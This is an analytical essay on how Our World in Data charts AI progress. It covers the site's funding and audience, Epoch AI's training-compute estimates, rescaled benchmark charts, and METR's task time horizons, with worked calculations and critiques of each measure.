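# Our World in Data's coverage of artificial intelligence progress

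## What Our World in Data publishes on AI and who reads it

Our World in Data is a free, non-profit website that explains long-run global trends to general readers through charts and articles. Its authors cover more than 120 topics, many of them long studied in development research, such as poverty, disease and carbon emissions. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. Since late 2022 they have charted how much computation is used to train AI systems, how the systems score on tests, how many people use them and how much companies spend on them. They have also written up surveys of what experts and the public expect. They take the underlying figures from research groups, companies and pollsters, so the quality of the AI coverage depends on those groups' measurements as well as on how the site's authors handle them.

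Researchers at the University of Oxford write Our World in Data's content, and Global Change Data Lab, a UK charity, owns and publishes the site, according to the site's *About* page. Max Roser, who founded the site, directs the charity with Esteban Ortiz-Ospina. The trustees come largely from economics, statistics and broadcasting, judging by their biographies on the site's *Board of Trustees* page. The chair, Hetan Shah, runs the British Academy, and Andrew Dilnot used to chair the UK Statistics Authority. Grants and reader donations pay for the work. The charity reported 2025 income of £4.55 million and an average staff of 14 in its *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). The site has over 14,000 interactive charts, so the team is small for its output, even with the Oxford researchers added.

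### The AI articles in order

Roser wrote the first five AI articles in under four months. *The brief history of artificial intelligence* came out on 6 December 2022 and paired a chart of training computation with one of test scores in language and image recognition. Nine days later he published an essay on why the public should care about AI. In February 2023 he published an article on when experts expect human-level AI and another on how much technology can change within one lifetime. The fifth, in March 2023, covered the money and people that had gone into AI. Our World in Data's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gathers these articles with the charts. Its named authors are Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Roser.

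The next long article came almost two years later, in January 2025, when Samborska argued in *Scaling up* that recent advances owed more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. The team also publishes Data Insights, each consisting of one chart and a few paragraphs. A typical one, *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years*, credits the growth to the transformer, a design introduced around 2017 that processes a whole stretch of text at once and can therefore distinguish which kind of "bank" a sentence is about. There are also plain data updates, such as a chart of driverless-taxi travel in California that Our World in Data planned to refresh every quarter.

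Two articles from late 2026 are more pointed. In November, Roser (2026) compared five US opinion surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In December, Hannah Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) called for companies to disclose how much computation goes into their models in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. They write that without those figures, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the recent progress came from more computation and how much from better methods. This reasoning fits poorly with the claim in *Scaling up*.

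### Reading the charts

A few terms recur in nearly all of this work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and a petaFLOP is 10^15 of them. Engineers often use similar abbreviations for operations per second, but here a FLOP is a single operation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems, and sometimes people, are scored. It stops being useful for comparing good systems once they all solve nearly every task.

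Training compute has grown so much that, on an ordinary axis, all but the latest models would sit near the bottom of the chart. Bachler and his co-authors therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. They warn that the chart "might not look very steep", although each gridline marks a thousandfold difference.

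A quantity that grows at a constant rate makes a straight line on such an axis, and its doubling time sums up the slope:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(growth ratio)

Suppose a quantity rises from 10 to 80 in 18 months. The growth ratio is 8 and ln 2 / ln 8 is one third, so the doubling time is six months. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so at that pace the line would take about five years to climb between gridlines that are a thousandfold apart. The formula uses only the first and last values, so the result doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed down in between, or whether somebody picked an unusual starting point.

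### From a dataset to a reader

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* documents nearly every step behind its chart of how many people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). The data come from Microsoft, whose software logs, in anonymised form, whether people visited any of 19 AI tools. A single visit in the period is enough to count. The logs come mainly from Windows desktops and tablets, so Microsoft scales the counts up to cover phones and other devices, adjusting for how common each kind of device is in a country and how many users share data with the company. Where it has too little data for a country, it uses the regional average, which is why several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. One of the 19 tools is Microsoft's own Copilot, so the company is measuring a market in which it competes.

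Our World in Data's team retrieved the file on 12 June 2026 and labelled the result "with minor processing". Across the site, processing can mean standardising country names, converting units or calculating per-person figures. For this indicator, the team copied the world total from Microsoft's report because no simple average of the country values would reproduce it. The notes published with the chart begin with a warning that these are "modeled estimates, not survey data". The page also gives the dates of the last update and the next one (January 2027), a suggested citation, and a link to download the data.

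Our World in Data processes some datasets more than others. It labels *Computation used to train notable AI models* "with major processing". The data come from a database of over 3,700 models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and many of the values are estimates. The page's dates also seem inconsistent, since it gives its last update as 12 March 2025 but cites a source dated 2026.

A chart can move from its data page into an article, and from there to other people's websites. Our World in Data licenses its charts, articles and data under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the work if they credit it. Material from third parties keeps its own terms. Phillips Library's *History of AI and Neural Networks*, a guide to AI in higher education, refers students to *The brief history of artificial intelligence* and credits two of its charts under the licence,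 including the chart of training computation. A student who sees a copied image of a chart will probably see who made it, but has to go back to the data page to learn which values are estimates.

### What the coverage is for

Our World in Data covers AI to inform the public as well as to record the technology's progress. Roser (2022), in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, starts from the observation that a small group of technologists currently decides how AI gets built. He thinks the people at these few firms understand how powerful the technology is becoming. But if the wider public stays uninformed, he writes, "we leave it to a few entrepreneurs and engineers" to decide how AI changes everyone's lives. He therefore wants the public to learn enough to take part in those decisions. The topic page gives the same aim, which is to "help change this status quo".

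This argument has a gap, because being informed does not by itself let people decide anything. They also need votes, regulators, courts or some power over the companies, which charts do not provide. The charts are at most a precondition, but they may still be quite valuable, since most people could otherwise find out little about the inputs to a large AI model.

Another worry is that a reference site that urges its readers to be concerned is no longer only a reference site. The charity's legal objects commit it to "objective, impartial research", and its trustees list "perceived bias" among the risks to its reputation. Yet the subtitle of the December 2026 article says companies "should have to" report their computing power, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, summarised the case in her own newsletter "to spread the word further". Roser's article on US opinion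 ends by telling the AI industry to take the public's concerns much more seriously.

Our World in Data has never promised to be indifferent to outcomes. Its stated mission is to "drive informed action" on the world's largest problems, among which it counts existential risks, and the charity's legal objects include improving the quality of public debate. The trustees respond to the risk of perceived bias by pointing to strict standards for sourcing and editorial review. These help ensure accuracy, which anyone can easily check by downloading the data and comparing it with the original, but a point of view would show in the choice of what to chart and what headline to put above it. Calling for companies to publish a number is mild advocacy, and the number would also improve the site's own chart. Titling an essay with a call for all of us to make sure AI "goes well" is stronger advocacy, though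 readers can accept the charts without accepting the title.

### Funders

Funding is the other possible source of bias. Asked on an online forum whether donors shape the content, Edouard Mathieu replied in *To what degree is the content on OWID decided by OWID* that the team plans and writes all of it without direct input from funders, who never review work before publication. The question was about Longview, whose 2020 grant preceded an article on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. Mathieu said the grant carried no conditions and had nothing to do with the article, which came out about two years later. He did acknowledge a looser connection, which is that Longview donated because it saw a charity that cares about humanity's long-term future, and the charity published the article because it does care about that. This seems the right way to think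 about donors here, since a funder can influence what gets published by choosing whom to fund, without dictating the content.

The 2025 accounts do not make clear who pays for the AI articles. The Gates Foundation gave £1.47 million, about a third of all income, and the Wellcome Trust gave £0.47 million. Both grants were for stated purposes in health, development or climate, with no mention of AI. The Gates Foundation's notice of one large award, *Global Change Data Lab* (2024), describes help for media organisations that report on the UN's development goals. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds AI models, had earlier paid for tools to track the same goals, and Our World in Data spent the remaining £158,509 of that grant in 2024. Nearly half of the 2025 income, £2.2 million, came from unrestricted grants and large donations, and the accounts do not identify those donors.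 If the grants with stated purposes do not pay for the AI articles, this money presumably does.

Epoch AI, which supplies the training compute figures for the site's best-known AI chart, has funders with a closer interest in the subject. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $4.13 million for Epoch AI over two years as part of its programme on risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* mentions a study of AI in 2030 commissioned by Google DeepMind, which builds AI. Neither payment is evidence that Epoch AI's estimates are slanted, and the two funders are unlikely to want the same slant.

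### Readers

Global Change Data Lab counted about 168,000 page views a day in 2025, or more than 60 million over the year. Its *Trustees' Report* for 2024 put that year's figure at about 163,000 a day. At that growth rate, traffic would take about 23 years to double, by the formula above. Most people see the charts elsewhere. Wikipedia pages showed them to readers over 600 million times in 2025, and around 8,000 media articles and 8,300 academic publications referred to the site.

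Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* gives a much larger figure of around 100 million users annually. That cannot be the website's audience in 2025, since 100 million visitors would produce at least 100 million page views. The figure may come from the pandemic years, when news organisations everywhere relied on the site's vaccination data, or it may include people who saw the charts on other platforms. The team's own phrase, "tens of millions of readers each year", fits the page counts better.

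Only part of this audience comes for AI, probably a small part. Our World in Data's *Top of the Charts* (2025) ranked the year's five most popular items in each of six categories: charts, new articles, Data Insights, topic pages, social media posts and datasets. No AI item made any of the lists. *Scaling up* was eligible for the list of new articles and had been out for eleven months, but an article on the baby boom came first. The ranking predates the two articles of late 2026, which may have done better.

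The charity also reports citations in the 2025 Economic Report of the President and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a report by presidential advisers on how the United States should respond to AI. It does not specify which charts they cited, so it is unclear whether they used its charts on AI. A report on AI and economic divergence could as easily have used a chart of economic growth.

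All of these figures measure exposure. Roser's stated aim was a public informed enough to take part in decisions about AI, but the charity's annual report contains no measurement of what readers know or believe after reading. This would not be very hard to test. Researchers could show an AI article to a random half of a survey panel and ask both halves the same questions.

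## The chart of training computation

Our World in Data's best-known AI chart plots each notable AI model since 1950 as a dot, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on a logarithmic vertical axis. The first dot is Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built to find its way through a maze. By January 2025, the highest dot was at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI decides which models are notable. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the chart's data page, a model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important, or cost more than a million dollars to train. The chart therefore includes cheap university models with many citations alongside expensive commercial ones. It isn't a history of the biggest models, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

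### How Epoch AI estimates a dot

Some developers report their training compute, and Epoch AI copies the figure. For other models its researchers mostly use one of two formulas, which they explain in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One counts operations from the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. To process an example, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

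The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs because of memory and network delays.

Take ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that one V100 chip does in 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 × 10^12 operations per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the estimate is

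2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

or 8.1 million petaFLOP. If utilisation was really 0.5, the total would be two thirds higher. That sounds like a lot, but it would move the dot by less than a tenth of the gap between gridlines.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because this avoids guessing the utilisation. But different ways of counting can give different results. For the original transformer of 2017, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with the model's 213 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens it processed in training, gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from parameters in look-up tables, which need no arithmetic.

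When a company publishes too little for either formula, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. Its researchers fit a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute they know, then use it to find the compute that would produce the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model's developer gets about as much ability out of each operation as the others do. If the developer has found better methods, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, since they are calculated from scores in the first place.

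Every record has a confidence label. "Confident" means with 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labelled speculative because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. Epoch AI puts a small question mark on speculative models in its own graph. The version in Our World in Data's December 2026 article uses one colour for reported figures and another for all estimates, so readers cannot tell which estimates are speculative.

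It is also slightly unclear what the total includes. In its methods guide, Epoch AI counts pretraining, the long first stage. It records fine-tuning, the more specialised training that follows, in a separate column. Our World in Data's page describes the total as the sum of the two. The difference is small for a model with little fine-tuning, but developers now do a good deal of training after the first stage.

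### How fast the dots rise

Our World in Data has published three different figures for the doubling time of training computation before 2010. Roser gave about 20 months in *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), Samborska gave roughly two years in *Scaling up* (2025), and a passage that the website Human Progress copied from Our World in Data gives 21 months. All three sources put the doubling time since 2010 at about six months.

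Small differences between the early figures compound over time. Over the 60 years from 1950 to 2010, doubling every 20 months gives 36 doublings, or growth of about 70 billion times. Doubling every two years gives 30 doublings, or about one billion times. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, which may be why the figure has changed.

Roser illustrates the later rate with two models. Training AlexNet, an image-recognition system, took 470 petaFLOP in 2012, more than for any system before it. Training PaLM, a Google language model, took 2.5 billion petaFLOP ten years later. This 5.3-million-fold increase amounts to 22.3 doublings in 120 months, or one every 5.4 months. Roser's endnote is inconsistent, first giving PaLM's figure as 2.7 billion petaFLOP and then dividing 2.5 billion by 470, but the higher figure only shortens the doubling time to 5.3 months.

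Doubling every six months for ten years would give only a one-million-fold increase, about a fifth of the increase from AlexNet to PaLM. Both models were at or near the record for their time, so comparing them tracks the largest training runs. The six-month figure describes a line through all the notable models, including small ones that qualified through citations. If Epoch AI added a hundred small, much-cited models from 2022, the line would flatten without changing the comparison of AlexNet with PaLM. The million-dollar criterion probably steepens the line, because it adds costly models to the recent years and presumably very few to the early ones.

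The record for known training compute can also go unbroken while the trend line keeps rising. According to the passage on Human Progress, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 47 billion petaFLOP, so Gemini was very likely the model for which Samborska reported a maximum of 50 billion petaFLOP in January 2025. If so, the record had stood for about a year, while a trend of doubling every six months implies a fourfold rise over that time. Perhaps nobody had trained a bigger model, or perhaps somebody had and Epoch AI could not estimate its compute.

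### Larger systems or better methods

Samborska used these trends to argue that larger systems, with more data, parameters and compute, mattered more than breakthroughs. Since 2010, she wrote, training data had doubled every nine to ten months and parameters about every year. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained on an estimated 4 billion tokens, less text than the English Wikipedia contains. GPT-4 (2023) was trained on almost 13 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much text as the English Wikipedia.

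Her growth rates are roughly consistent with each other. By the counting formula, compute is proportional to parameters times data. If parameters double every 12 months and data every nine to ten, compute should double every 5.1 to 5.5 months, close to the six she gives. She also says that computing speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. Training compute doubles five times in that period, so her figures imply that developers need roughly 16 times the money to buy 32 times the operations.

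None of this shows how much of the progress came from larger systems and how much from better methods. Samborska points out that bigger systems tend to do better even without substantial changes to the algorithms. The studies she cites support this, but they don't show that size helped more than better methods did. She also states that much of the recent improvement came simply from scaling up existing systems, but for this she cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which was itself a new design. Roser had already noted in a 2022 endnote that the compute needed for a given performance was falling exponentially, which is progress in method.

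Samborska also argued that language models can gain new abilities abruptly as they grow. She wrote that early models struggled to add three-digit numbers, but that models could do it easily once they reached a certain size. She worried that harmful behaviour might also appear with little warning. In an endnote she gives the opposing view, held by some researchers, that the jump may come from how the test is scored. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of an answer right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as it grows. If an answer has ten digits and only a perfect one counts, the model's score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so a steady improvement looks like a sudden one.

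How tests are scored could explain many of the jumps, but someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum will still find that the model suddenly became useful. Either way, the chart of training compute doesn't show which ability will come next. Researchers need tests that give partial credit to predict that.

### What outsiders cannot tell

In the article dated 7 December 2026, Bachler and his co-authors no longer say that size mattered more. They want to know how much progress has come from better methods, which they call "know-how", because compute and know-how face different limits. More compute requires electricity that local grids cannot always supply and advanced chips, which very few factories make and to which governments can restrict access. If most progress has come from compute, these limits could slow it down. Know-how has no such bottleneck, they write, so progress that depends on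 it could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when growth from longer working hours had an obvious ceiling and growth from better machines did not.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Researchers need computers to try out new methods, so a shortage of chips would probably slow the growth of know-how too. The effect would be less direct, though, because one discovery can improve every later model.

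The data are too poor to measure either share. Bachler and his co-authors warn that estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A thirtyfold error is 4.9 doublings, or about two and a half years of growth at the six-month rate, so a model exactly on trend could appear that far ahead of it or behind it. Ritchie adds that half of the models have no estimate and so do not appear on the chart. Most of the missing ones are leading models. In her timeline of leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. The recent models on the chart are therefore mostly ones that were not leading.

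With published totals for training compute, outsiders could compare each new model with an older one that used the same amount. If the new model does better, the improvement must come from something else, such as better methods or better data. The totals would not include the computation that models use when they answer questions, which can also raise their scores.

### The case for making companies publish

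Ritchie notes that the companies already know their compute totals, because they need them for reports to regulators, and could publish them by the end of the day. This makes compute a good first request, since a company asked for something like public reporting of security incidents can always say that it needs more time to set it up. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, have also called for openness. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company wants to be "extremely transparent".

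Voluntary disclosure has not produced the training compute figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of AI developers, gave an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and new companies in the index that year, but 40 is low in any case. A company that discloses alone also helps its rivals and gets nothing from them in return. A law requiring every company to publish would remove that disadvantage, which is probably the best argument for one.

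Companies object that the numbers are commercial secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously they take secrecy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A single total per model reveals much less than that sort of evidence. Rivals could combine the total with the model's test scores to work out how efficient the company's training is, but they would not learn how the company achieved that efficiency. Publishing the total would do the company some harm, but the harm seems modest.

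Another objection is that companies would count computation differently. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, commented that there are several ways to report FLOP and that an operation on an older chip is not equivalent to one on a newer system. It is also unclear whether models that differ only by a little fine-tuning of the same base model need separate entries. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) raises this problem and suggests that regulators might deal with developers or whole families of models instead.

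These problems are smaller than they look. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half as many operations for the same computation. This twofold error is small compared with a thirtyfold uncertainty, and a company could prevent it by stating its counting rule next to the number.

### Anthropic's upper bound

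On 4 December 2026, three days before the article came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some had taken considerably less, and some of the models under the bound had advanced the frontier of AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN reports a clarification that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

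The bound is only twice the maximum of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in Samborska's article. If training computation had kept doubling every six months, the record would have risen about 14-fold in the 23 months after that article, to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models are therefore at most a seventh of the size the trend would have predicted for the largest model, measured by training computation.

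This does not refute the trend, because a company's models include small, cheap ones, and "most" allows for exceptions among the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But he has lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10^26, and he now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26. In 2025 Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick, in a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models are still below 10^26 FLOP.

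The figure also bears on the dispute over know-how. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with at most twice the training compute of the 2023 record-holder, so extra compute cannot explain much of their lead over it. McCandlish himself credits better algorithms with a large part of recent progress. He expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. *Scaling up* seems to explain progress in 2026 poorly, though it may have been right about the years up to GPT-4.

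A developer can use a large model to help train a smaller one, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic did this with one of its Opus models. The smaller model's total might then omit the computation used to train the larger one, and some of what looks like know-how would really be compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Much of that spending must go to things the chart does not cover, such as experiments and answering customers, rather than to the final training of released models.

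The bound matters for regulation too. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Public debate about such a threshold cannot be sensible if only companies and regulators know which models exceed it.

The statement answers only a small part of the request from Bachler and his co-authors. They asked for a number for each model, but Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models, without naming them, which is not enough to add any of them to the chart. McCandlish conceded that disclosure has a competitive downside but judged the issue important enough to accept it, which makes it harder for Anthropic to defend keeping the exact totals secret.

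Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute among different uses, which is useful but doesn't cover individual models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released the company's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. Kaplan's chart shows loss over time. Plotting loss against training compute instead would show how much less compute Anthropic now needs to reach the same loss, and so how much its pretraining know-how has improved.

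## Charts of what AI can do, how much it is used and what is spent on it

Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, published by Our World in Data, charts what AI systems can do as well as the compute used to train them. The capability chart compares AI systems with people on tests of language and image recognition. Each line shows the best AI scores in one field, such as handwriting or speech recognition. The lines start well below a horizontal line that marks human performance, and all of them had crossed it by the time Roser wrote the article in 2022.

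### One scale for many tests

Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who compiled the data, explain the scale in Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*. For each benchmark, they take the best AI score in the paper that introduced it as the starting point. Our World in Data sets this first score to −100 and human performance to 0, so that

position = 100 × (AI score − human score) / |first AI score − human score|

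Suppose AI systems first scored 40% on a test, people score 90% and the best system now scores 80%. The gap to people has shrunk from 50 points to 10, so the position on the chart is −20. If AI started at 88% on an easier test, people score 90% and the best system now scores 89.6%, the position is also −20. The chart therefore shows a doubled score and a gain of 1.6 points at the same position.

A perfect score would be +20 on the harder test and +500 on the easier one, so a line's height above the human level depends mostly on how close the first system already was to human performance. For image recognition, *ImageNet* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts the plain accuracy separately.

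Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that plain test scores can rank systems but cannot show how much better one is than another. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a point on a test can represent a small gain in ability or a huge one. The rescaled chart has the same problem, even though every line runs from −100 to 0.

The dates when testing began are partly arbitrary too. AI took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition but only a few years on the newer tests, so progress appears to have sped up. Roser warns in an endnote against making too much of this. Researchers could have started testing language understanding much earlier, he writes, and its line would then have risen much more slowly.

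### Which people set the human level

The zero line marks human performance, but the kind of person tested can differ from one benchmark to the next. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an attempt to estimate several kinds of ability from benchmark scores, reports that people without special skills have mostly taken the benchmarks that humans find easy. The current chart puts human performance at zero for both HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Beating an ordinary person at HellaSwag is a much smaller achievement than beating a specialist at MMLU. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* describes an attempt to put human baselines on the same scale as models and benchmarks, which seems better than drawing every human baseline at zero.

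When the World Economic Forum (2022) republished the essay, the heading above the chart said that the language and image recognition abilities of AI "are now comparable to those of humans". On Our World in Data's site, the heading now says only that they "have developed very rapidly". This weaker claim fits Roser's caveats better, since he writes that outside the tests AI can fail in surprising ways and does not reliably match people. The essay's revision note mentions only grammar and layout, not this change.

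### Tests that run out

Our World in Data's chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* now covers 12 fields, including code generation and maths problems. Its data end in 2023. The team last updated them in April 2024 and expects the next update in January 2027.

This kind of chart can become outdated within three years. In 2023, Contextual AI called the 2021 version of the same figure "hopelessly outdated". AI systems had saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year of its release, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. Stanford HAI's *AI benchmarks hit saturation* reports that progress also slowed on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, where the best system reached 91% in 2021 and improved by 0.1 percentage points the next year. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*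 (2022) covers 1,688 benchmarks in vision and language and finds that a large fraction quickly approached saturation.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) lists HumanEval, the programming test behind the chart's code generation line, among the saturated benchmarks. The line goes flat once the best systems all get nearly everything right, and a reader could easily conclude that AI has stopped improving when the test can no longer measure the improvement.

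One response is to chart harder tests. By June 2026, Our World in Data also had charts of the share of FrontierMath's very difficult mathematics problems that AI models solve, and of the best accuracy at CASP, a competition in predicting the shapes of proteins. Both charts use ordinary percentages, so they avoid the problem with rescaling. But both tests have a maximum score, so the charts will eventually stop showing progress.

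### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The other response is to measure how long a task AI can do. In a Data Insight of May 2025, Our World in Data (2025) charted METR's figures on software tasks. The length of a task is the time it takes a human professional. Before 2023, the best systems could only do tasks of about 10 seconds, such as picking the right file. By May 2025, they could do tasks of 20 minutes or more, such as finding and fixing bugs, with an 80% success rate.

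Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the time horizon. The details are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

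chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. That gap is about two and a half doublings. Our World in Data chose the stricter rate, which is the better choice for an article about jobs, though an employer would probably want more than 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The 50% rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task.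 On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After it revised its tasks in January 2026, the growth looked more like tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The figures in the Data Insight already implied a similar rate. The horizon grew 120-fold, from 10 seconds to 20 minutes, in roughly 29 months, which is 6.9 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months.

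### Objections to the time horizon

Some of that increase may have been easier than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore nearly do the 30-minute ones, but getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The 20 minutes reported in the Data Insight is within the range where difficulty hardly rises.

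The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts and relies on estimates for tasks without reliable times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon for any one model, unless, as ErnestScribbler notes, METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks.

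Critics worry most about whether the tasks resemble real work, and METR agrees that they mostly don't. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. When people judged the AI's work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

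In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the difference between time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores and those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes in September 2026, less than the 20 minutes that Our World in Data reported for the best systems sixteen months earlier.

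The two figures describe different work, and AI almost certainly did not get worse in between. One weakness of the comparison is that the long horizons are extrapolations, which METR did not measure. Another is that some jobs staff hand to an AI may be impossible, say because a file is missing. If more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80% on them, however short the jobs are. Naam discusses this objection to his argument. The gap is probably real but smaller than 33-fold, and it supports the Data Insight's caveat that it is "unclear how much these results generalize".

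### METR's latest figures

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough to test the newest models. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough for the model to fail them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

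*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, but the models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, though recent models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

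### How the 2022 essay has aged

Roser used examples as well as test scores to show what AI could do. One figure has nine generated images, from a blurry grey face in 2014 to a photorealistic 2022 picture of a crowned Pomeranian on a throne with two tiger soldiers beside it. In another, Google's PaLM explains six jokes, including an anti-joke meant to confuse the listener. These examples are easier to understand than a score of −20, but the developers picked them for their own papers, so they show what a system managed at least once without showing how often it failed.

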